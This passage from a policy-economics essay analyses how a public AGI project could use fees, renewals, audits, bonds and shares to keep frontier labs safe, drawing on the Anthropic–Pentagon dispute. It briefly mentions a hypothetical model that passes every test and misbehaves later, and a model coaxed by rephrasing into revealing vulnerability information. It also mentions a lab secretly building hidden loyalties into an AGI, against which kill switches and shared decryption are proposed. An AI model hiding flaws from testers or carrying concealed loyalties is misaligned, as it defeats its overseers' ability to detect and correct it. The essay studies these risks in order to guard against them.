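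The dispute also won Anthropic some customers. Quartz reports that Claude downloads rose 51% over the weekend when OpenAI announced its deal, and that the number of clients spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February. One investor told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon agreement was "really just one contract". Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, but it could clearly survive whatever it lost.

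Many people admired Anthropic for refusing to help with mass surveillance. A lab dropped for hiding a security breach would get much less sympathy, and businesses would have good reason to avoid it. A lab that a respected public project dropped for unsafe work may therefore lose more than Anthropic did in the dispute.

A buyer has little control over damage to a lab's reputation. An official who later decides that a penalty was too harsh can't undo part of that damage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the courts rule.

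### Whose wishes future business serves

The Pentagon used the prospect of future business to get fewer restrictions on a model. A safety-minded project could use the same pressure to get more testing or stronger security. The incentive pushes a lab towards whatever the buyer wants, which may not be safety.

Anthropic told the Pentagon, among other things, that its product was not reliable enough for a particular use. A safe AI project would want to hear such warnings, but labs may stop giving them if they learn that they can be dropped for it. A project could reduce this risk by promising not to count a written refusal on safety grounds against renewal until independent experts had considered it.

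Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the deeper problem is that the United States is making rules for military AI through contracts. She calls this "regulation by contract" and argues that procurement can't substitute for public law.

A contract binds only the parties that signed it, so each lab negotiates its own limits on surveillance and weapons. The public may never see the full text of these contracts. OpenAI revised an important term within days because of public anger, and its chief executive announced the change on social media.

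A lab also has little power to enforce its terms against a government. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects to the government's conduct must usually keep working and claim money later. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a type of deal that falls outside the main purchasing rules and has only the dispute procedures the two sides negotiate. In either case, the government decides at the time whether a use is lawful, and any ruling is likely to come after the disputed use.

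Walking away may not help, because it removes the technology altogether and only after the misuse has happened. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Technical controls could block a forbidden use as it happened, and OpenAI says it has kept such controls. But it is unclear whether the controls or the "any lawful use" wording would prevail if the two conflicted.

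Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should settle these questions. One objection is that legislation is slow, while contracts can change as quickly as the models do. When no law covers a use, a contract may be the only limit available. Still, her argument exposes a gap in the economic case for either incentive. Fees and future business can make a lab do what officials want, whether or not officials want the right thing.

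An international project could put its most important limits in its founding treaty, then use fees and renewals to make labs respect them. That way, an official could not offer a lab another year on its contract in exchange for removing a safeguard. The treaty would also bind the project's members, which a contract with a lab is unlikely to do.

### Three kinds of project

The Pentagon was one customer among many. A public project could have far more power over a lab if it controlled the largest computing clusters, or if its members banned frontier training outside the project. The table shows the rent in each case, using invented figures. It divides the ban into two cases because the rent depends heavily on whether the lab may sell the models it builds for the project.

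| Per year | One customer among many | Project controls the largest clusters | Ban, lab may not sell the models | Ban, lab may sell the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee, if earned in full | $10 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Plus other benefits of taking part | $2 million | $2 billion | None | $5 billion |
| Less what the same people and equipment would clear elsewhere | −$8 million | −$1.5 billion | −$0.2 billion | −$0.2 billion |
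| **Rent** | **$4 million** | **$1.5 billion** | **$0.8 billion** | **$5.8 billion** |
| Value today of five years' rent | $11 million | $4.0 billion | $2.2 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Fee at risk this year | $6 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Chance of exclusion at which the two deter equally | 56% | 12% | 23% | 3% |

The calculation uses a discount factor of 0.8, which allows for a fairly high chance that the project ends early. The last row assumes that the project has noticed a fault and would withhold the whole at-risk fee. If the lab thinks exclusion is more likely than the percentage shown, future business is the stronger incentive.

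### One customer among many

In the first column, exclusion outweighs the fee at risk only if the lab thinks exclusion is more likely than not. But neither would matter much to a company with Anthropic's revenue in late 2026. Five years of rent would equal about an hour and a half of its sales, and the fee at risk would equal less than an hour.

A larger fee would not easily solve this. If a lab could gain $100 million by moving its best staff to commercial products, the fee at risk would have to be at least that large, which is ten times the full yearly fee in the table.

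Governments could increase a lab's potential loss by acting together. The State and Treasury Departments also stopped using Anthropic, and the company's expected public-sector revenue was five times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. A rating that every member of an international project had to consider might have a similar effect. But Anthropic's total expected public-sector revenue was still under 1% of its sales at the third-quarter rate.

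A project in this position would do better to test what it buys and refuse products that fail. It should not expect either incentive to change how a lab runs the rest of its business.

### A project that controls the largest clusters

A project with enough computers could offer labs something they might not be able to buy, such as the giant training runs in MacAskill's sketch. The second column assumes that the project lets the lab use some of the computers for its own products, and that this is worth $2 billion a year to the lab.

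The lab's whole incentive to stay comes from this allocation. Without it, the lab would earn a $1 billion fee for work by people and equipment that could make $1.5 billion in profit elsewhere, so it would gain by leaving. Access to a giant cluster is worth less to a lab if the project owns everything produced on it, although the lab's researchers would still learn from the work.

If exclusion also means losing the allocation of computing time, the risk of exclusion outweighs the fee once the lab thinks the chance is 12%. The project could also cut the allocation by a tenth after a mediocre year, which would cost the lab $200 million. Computing time can therefore work much like a fee, but a project might be able to put more of it at risk.

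The benefit depends on how much computing power a lab can buy elsewhere. Augment's account of Anthropic's finances includes a reported contract for $1.25 billion of computing a month from xAI and a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud. A project would need enormous clusters to attract a lab with suppliers like these. If commercial capacity grew until the lab's people and equipment could make a profit of $3 billion a year elsewhere, the rent would fall to zero.

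A government can threaten a lab's supply of computers without owning them. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), Hegseth's order to military contractors, read literally, would have forced a company that sells Anthropic vital chips to stop dealing with it. That would have threatened Anthropic's survival, whereas losing the Pentagon agreement did not.

Rewarding a lab with computing power is also a safety risk, because the lab might use it to train more dangerous models of its own. The project could require the lab to use the computing power only to run models that the project had already approved. The reward would then be worth less to the lab, but probably still more than most fees.

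### A project outside which members ban frontier training

Under a ban, an excluded lab could still sell its older models, build applications or do smaller training runs, but it could not stay at the frontier. How much it would lose depends largely on what the ban still allows. If better methods let labs build competitive models with smaller runs, the project would gradually lose its leverage over them under a fixed limit on computing.

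The ban alone gives the lab a rent of $0.8 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion it gets from the allocation of computing time. The ban leaves the lab with nowhere better to go, but the lab gains little by staying because the project owns the models. A right to sell the models raises the rent to $5.8 billion, and exclusion then outweighs the fee even if the lab thinks exclusion is only 3% likely. A project must therefore give a lab something worth keeping as well as close off its alternatives. That conclusion doesn't depend on the invented figures, though the ordering does.

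No government has banned frontier training outside a public project. The closest evidence is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue its case, and the department later lifted the restrictions.

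The episode shows that a government has much more power over a lab when it can stop the lab from selling its best models to anyone, and that this power can be blunt. Media reports traced the decision to Amazon researchers who had gotten information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the problem minor, and dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal in a model that writes secure code.

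A ban would also make it harder for a lab to refuse an unsafe request. Anthropic could afford to turn the Pentagon down because nearly all its revenue came from other customers, but refusing would be much harder for a lab that stood to lose $15.6 billion. As a project comes closer to being the only buyer, its safety depends more on the judgement of its own officials, which strengthens the case for putting limits in public law.

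The penalty also might not fall on the people whose behaviour it was meant to change. If the project dropped one lab, that lab's researchers could look for jobs at another lab in the project, while its shareholders bore most of the loss. Managers who expected to find new jobs easily would have less reason to worry about exclusion than the rent suggests.

### Depending on one or two labs

A ban on frontier training outside the project raises what a lab has to lose, but it can also make the project less likely to drop the lab, because potential replacements would gradually lose their skills or never acquire them. If only one lab were capable, the project might not be able to make even a 3% chance of exclusion credible.

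If a government can't do without a lab, it may try to force the lab to keep working, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. But a lab that knows the government would force it to stay has no reason to fear exclusion, so the project would have to rely on fees, legal penalties and the lab's own sense of responsibility.

Having two labs gives the project only limited leverage. The project could drop one and give its work to the other, but the remaining lab would know it was safe from being dropped. Officials would foresee this and hesitate to drop the first. With three labs, the project could drop one and still have two competing for its work. The Pentagon seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it announced in June that it would no longer depend on a single AI provider.

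Even with a rival ready, a project would need the departing lab's help for a while. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after the designation, and Amodei offered to do so at nominal cost. A lab that thought the project had treated it unfairly might be less cooperative, so the contract should set the terms of departure from the start.

A project that needed a lab too much to exclude it could instead suspend some of the benefits of taking part. In the last column of the table, losing the right to sell the project's models for three months would cost the lab $1.25 billion, two and a half times the fee at risk. The lab's researchers would keep working for the project during the suspension, so the threat would be easier to believe than a threat of exclusion.

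Switching off models that people already use would harm the lab's customers, though. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, made this objection in June, because companies were using Anthropic's models to find flaws in their own software. A project could avoid most of this harm by letting existing customers keep their service while only stopping the lab from releasing new models or signing new customers.

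## Can the project see unsafe work in time, and what happens near the end?

A lab has reason to fear exclusion only if officials discover its faults while it still has a place in the project to lose. Officials may discover a fault too late because it stays hidden until after the renewal decision, or because the project is about to end anyway.

### Faults that stay hidden

An AI lab's poor work could take any of these forms:

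| | Example | Fee tied to a written target | Prospect of renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project can prove it | Access logs show that staff copied a model to an unapproved computer | Deters it | Deters it |
| The project can see it but not prove it | Testers barely try to make a model misbehave | Misses it | Deters it |
| It shows only after the renewal decision | A model passes every test and misbehaves a year later | Misses it | Misses it |

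In Watson's framework, both sides see the result of each period's work before the next period starts, so the prospect of renewal can encourage careful testing that no contract could describe. But if a model has a hidden flaw, the project will renew the lab's contract believing the work was good.

Late discovery still matters if the lab has more renewals to come. In the earlier example, a lab that cheated had a one-in-four chance of losing ten years of rent at $40 million a year. The table uses the same figures and varies only how long the project takes to find the fault.

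| When the project finds the fault | Threat of losing future business | Threat of losing the fee |
|---|---|---|
| The same year | $59 million | $25 million |
| Two years later | $42 million | None |
| Five years later | $22 million | None |
| Ten years later | None | None |

The last column assumes the project has already paid that year's fee and can't reclaim it. The figures for future business are probably too high, because the chance of finding a fault at all is likely to fall as staff leave and the lab replaces its models.

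### Working harder before a renewal

A contractor can also save its best work for when the buyer is deciding whether to renew. *Building Reputation for Contract Renewal* (Iossa and Rey, 2013) begins with the staff canteen of an Italian economics department. In January 2006 the caterer was serving overcooked pasta in an oily sauce. The food improved in November, shortly before the caterer's five-year contract expired. The university renewed the contract in December, and by the end of January the food was as bad as before.

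Iossa and Rey cite studies that found similar patterns elsewhere. Professional basketball players performed better in the year before they signed a multi-year contract and worse afterwards. British train companies made more voluntary investments towards the end of their franchises. French water contracts had lower prices close to expiry, although that study compared different towns in a single year rather than following the same contracts over time.

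In Iossa and Rey's model, a firm is either good or poor at the work, and its ability can change from year to year. A firm that does good work this year has a probability *k* of being good next year, while one that does poor work has a probability of only 1 − *k*. A poor firm can invest to improve, which makes this year's work good and next year's more likely to be good. The buyer sees the quality but can't prove it to a court, so the firm's only reward for quality comes at renewal, when it earns more if the buyer expects good work.

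The most recent year tells the buyer everything that the earlier years could, so only the last year of the contract affects the renewal. Doing good work in that year raises the firm's later income by an amount worth

*d*(2*k* − 1)*V*

today, where *d* is the discount factor and *V* is how much more a year of good work is worth than a year of poor work.

Suppose a lab has a two-year contract, *d* and *k* are both 0.9, and *V* is $50 million. The reward for a good final year is $36 million, so a poor lab that could fix its security for $20 million will do so in the second year. Fixing it in the first year would only improve the lab's chance of not having to pay for a fix later. That is worth $14.4 million, less than the fix costs, so the lab waits.

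If *k* is only 0.6, the reward falls to $9 million and the lab never makes the fix. In frontier AI, *k* could easily be that low, because a lab's record with this year's models may be a poor guide to how it will handle the next generation.

A lab can also become complacent. In a variant of the model, the firm doesn't know its own ability and judges it from its results. With *k* at 0.9 again, a lab would spend up to $32 million on improvement after a bad first year but less than $4 million after a good one, because a good year leads it to expect to do well anyway.

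These results don't require several buyers to compete for the firm. Iossa and Rey also consider a single public buyer that could do the work itself. If the buyer expects good work, it offers a price high enough to ensure that the firm accepts, and a firm with low costs keeps the difference as rent. The firm therefore has the same reason to impress the buyer just before renewal.

### How long the contract should be

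If a project renews contracts often, the lab is always close to a decision, but it gains less by improving before any one renewal because it could improve before the next instead. Longer contracts make the lab more likely to improve before each renewal, but they also mean fewer renewals.

The next table applies Iossa and Rey's formulas to a poor lab that would have to spend $100 million to improve. The other figures are the same, with *k* at 0.9.

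| Contract length | Chance that a poor lab improves in the last year | Value today of all improvements, less their cost |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 22% | $56 million |
| Two years | 53% | $63 million |
| Three years | 96% | $72 million |
| Four years | 100% | $61 million |

Three-year contracts are best here, but one-year contracts would be best if the improvement cost only $20 million. In the model, short contracts are generally better when improvements are cheap and last a long time, and long ones are better when improvements are expensive or soon out of date.

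By this reasoning, the fast pace of AI is an argument for long contracts. Acting on this conclusion would be risky, because in the model a year of poor work is only a modest loss, while one careless year at a frontier lab could do enormous harm. The result also depends on the model's setup. In an earlier version of the paper, Iossa and Rey found that more frequent renewals strengthen the effect of reputation.

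A lab approaching renewal might also only appear to improve. Instead of rebuilding its access controls, for example, it could assign extra staff to watch its systems until the review is over. When Iossa and Rey add a temporary effort of this kind to the model, a poor firm never chooses the lasting improvement in the final year, because the temporary effort costs less and looks the same to the buyer.

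Early in the contract, the firm prefers the lasting improvement if it costs less than 1 + *d*(2*k* − 1) times as much as the temporary effort, because the improvement may save the firm from having to make that effort later. When *d* and *k* are both 0.9, the limit is 1.72 times.

A project could reduce this problem by inspecting at random times, as Acea did, and by counting every year equally, as the Environmental Protection Agency's rating formula does. The lab would then have a reason to work steadily. But counting every year equally would require officials to give weight to old results even when they knew the lab had changed.

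### What outside auditors could add

Outside auditors might find a hidden fault before the project renews the contract. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would try to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

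These commitments implement an accord the companies reached with the White House in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and a buyer deciding on a renewal in the spring might still have no findings to use.

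Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could judge controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

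Auditors may also be unable to catch a lab that is determined to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best of current practice. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. Only the highest level would rule out significant deception by the company, and neither of the top two was feasible as of January 2026.

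For now, audits are likely to be better at finding careless work than at finding deliberate concealment, and both would be risks for a public project.

An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors:

- review slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals;
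- carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident;
- use automated monitoring for whatever changes quickly.

They also propose that a finding lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. This would make it harder for a lab to prepare for one annual inspection and relax afterwards.

The prospect of future business affects auditors too. If a lab chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that could lose it the client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, and recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. A public project could go further by hiring the auditors itself and giving them a right of access in the lab's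 first contract.

In the $40 million example, suppose audits raised the chance of noticing a fault from 50% to 80%. The threat of losing ten years of future business would rise from $59 million to $94 million, and the threat of losing the fee from $25 million to $40 million. Both grow in the same proportion, but a documented finding may also let the project prove something it could previously only see, and then make a fee depend on it. Better auditing might therefore strengthen fees as an incentive more than it strengthens the prospect of renewal.

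### When both sides know the last year

Even a project that notices every fault loses leverage over a lab as the project's end approaches. Suppose both sides know that the project will end after ten years, and that it pays the lab a premium each year only because it expects good work, whose quality it couldn't prove in court.

1. In year ten, the lab has no future business to lose, so it cuts corners.
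2. The project foresees this and refuses to pay the premium in year ten.
3. In year nine, the lab therefore has no later premium to lose, so it cuts corners then too.
4. The project foresees this as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

In theory, a known last year can destroy trust from the first year onward, an effect called backward unravelling. People don't usually follow the logic that far. In the Zurich experiments, quality held up for about ten of the 15 rounds before it dropped.

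The unravelling is also less severe if the contract fixes the lab's rent in writing, because the project then can't withdraw the premium in advance. The lab still has something to lose until the final year, but the amount shrinks each year. The table continues the $40 million example with a discount factor of 0.9. The fee can deter the lab equally every year, because a new $50 million is at risk each time.

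| Years of rent still to come | Future business | Fee | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | $59 million | $25 million | $84 million |
| Five | $37 million | $25 million | $62 million |
| Three | $24 million | $25 million | $49 million |
| Two | $17 million | $25 million | $42 million |
| One | $9 million | $25 million | $34 million |
| None (the last year) | $0 | $25 million | $25 million |

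The fee becomes the stronger incentive once three years are left. A lab that could gain $40 million by moving its best safety researchers to its own products would still keep its promise with two years left, but would break it with one year left.

In its final year, the public project can rely only on what a court would enforce. In Watson's example of the worker and the three projects, a formal bonus alone can still lead to Project B or C, either of which gives the two sides three quarters of the joint gain from Project A. The public project could likewise tie more of its money to written targets, accepting that the lab would neglect some things the targets missed.

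An uncertain end avoids the unravelling, because neither side can reason backwards from a known last year. Watson's framework also avoids it, by assuming that the relationship could continue for ever. If the project has a 25% chance of ending each year and the interest rate is 5%, the discount factor is about 0.71, and the threat of losing future business is worth $25 million in every year that the project survives.

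On average, such a project has three more years to run. The threat is about as large as it would be with exactly three years left, but it doesn't shrink as time passes.

The threat stays that large only if the end remains equally uncertain. If the lab came to believe that the project had a 50% chance of ending in a given year, the threat would fall to about $9 million. A lab might well realise before officials do that the end has become more likely, because its researchers would be the first to see how quickly the models were improving.

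### A project that makes its builders unnecessary

A project to build AGI has an unusual version of this problem, because AGI could replace the lab's own researchers. The lab would be working to make itself unnecessary, and the faster it succeeded, the less future business it would have to lose.

A lab earning $40 million a year in rent would also have a reason to delay, since it gains more the longer the project lasts. A slower project might be safer, but the lab could just as easily delay by holding back useful results as by testing more carefully.

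MacAskill expects the project to go on to build superintelligence after AGI. Someone would still have to run the computers and check the models' work. But a project with its own AGI might need far fewer people for this, and might not need a private lab to supply them.

MacAskill's draft treaty creates only an interim arrangement. In Forethought's text of the draft, definitive arrangements must replace it within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI.

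Until the committee declared that AGI had arrived, nobody would know when the interim arrangement would end, except that it could not last beyond 2045. After the declaration, both sides would know the latest date it could end. In the $40 million example, the threat would then be worth at most $37 million, and it would fall below the fee two years later. If AGI arrived in 2043, the lab would have only two years left and the threat would start at $17 million.

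Changing the date would mean amending the treaty, a major decision that the United States could not take alone.

The lab might still keep its work under the definitive arrangements. Suppose that, with one year left, it sees an even chance of ten more years at the same rent, but no chance if the project drops it first. The threat of being dropped would then be worth about $35 million instead of $9 million. But the draft has no terms for carrying a lab over, and COMSAT's experience at Intelsat suggests that governments might decide the matter by bargaining over national influence, with little regard for the contractor's performance.

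A lab may also have more to gain by cheating towards the end. MacAskill wants rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Someone at a lab who secretly built such loyalty into an AGI could gain enormous power, and losing a fee or a contract would hardly matter to them.

A project would need direct controls when the possible gain is that large. In MacAskill's sketch, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted models, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. He proposes these measures mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would also limit what a lab could do alone.

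### Keeping a hold on the lab after the end

For ordinary misconduct, a project could hold back part of the lab's fee until faults have had time to appear. Suppose it put $10 million of each year's $50 million at-risk fee into an independent, interest-bearing account and released the money three years after the project ended. If one serious fault could cost the lab the whole account, then by the tenth and last year the lab could lose the $100 million in the account plus the other $40 million of that year's fee. With a 50% chance of discovery, its expected loss from cheating would be $70 million instead of $25 million.

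When the deferred fee falls due, the project has an incentive to claim falsely that it has found a fault, because it no longer needs the lab and could save $100 million. An independent panel could decide whether there was a fault, but it would need evidence, so deferred fees work best for faults that appear late and leave evidence.

The lab could instead post a bond at the start, which it would forfeit if its work turned out to be unsafe. A bond gives the project full leverage over the lab from the first year, but it may have to be very large to prevent rare disasters. In the earlier example, carelessness saved a lab $10 million a year and raised the chance of a disaster by 1.5 percentage points. The lab would have to risk losing about $670 million for taking care to be worth the cost. A large company might be able to afford that, but a smaller one with safer methods might not be able to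 bid.

Shares in the project could put even more at stake. Forethought's text lets companies buy equity with a share of the profits but no votes. Non-founding members, including companies, could buy up to 23% of the equity in stages. MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so even a small stake in a project that size could be worth more than many years of fees.

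Owning shares is a weak incentive by itself. A lab with a 0.1% stake in a $1 trillion project would hold $1 billion in shares, and a shortcut that cost the project $5 billion would reduce the stake's value by only $5 million. The lab might also hide a fault to keep the share price up. Shares that the lab could sell only years later, and would forfeit for serious misconduct, would be a much stronger incentive. With a 50% chance of discovery, a lab holding $1 billion of such shares would expect to lose $500 million by cheating.

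Deferred fees, bonds and forfeitable shares work near the end because they don't depend on the project wanting to hire the lab again. They are all financial incentives, though, so a project that adopts them is relying on a larger, later version of a fee.

A past-performance rating is different because other buyers see it too, so the firm still has future business at stake. The project's members could agree to issue a final rating a few years after the work ended and to consider it in all their later contract awards. This might influence a firm that depends on government contracts, but a lab that gets less than 1% of its revenue from governments could largely ignore it. And if the project succeeded in building AGI, the lab might doubt that anyone would still be hiring AI developers by the time the rating came out.
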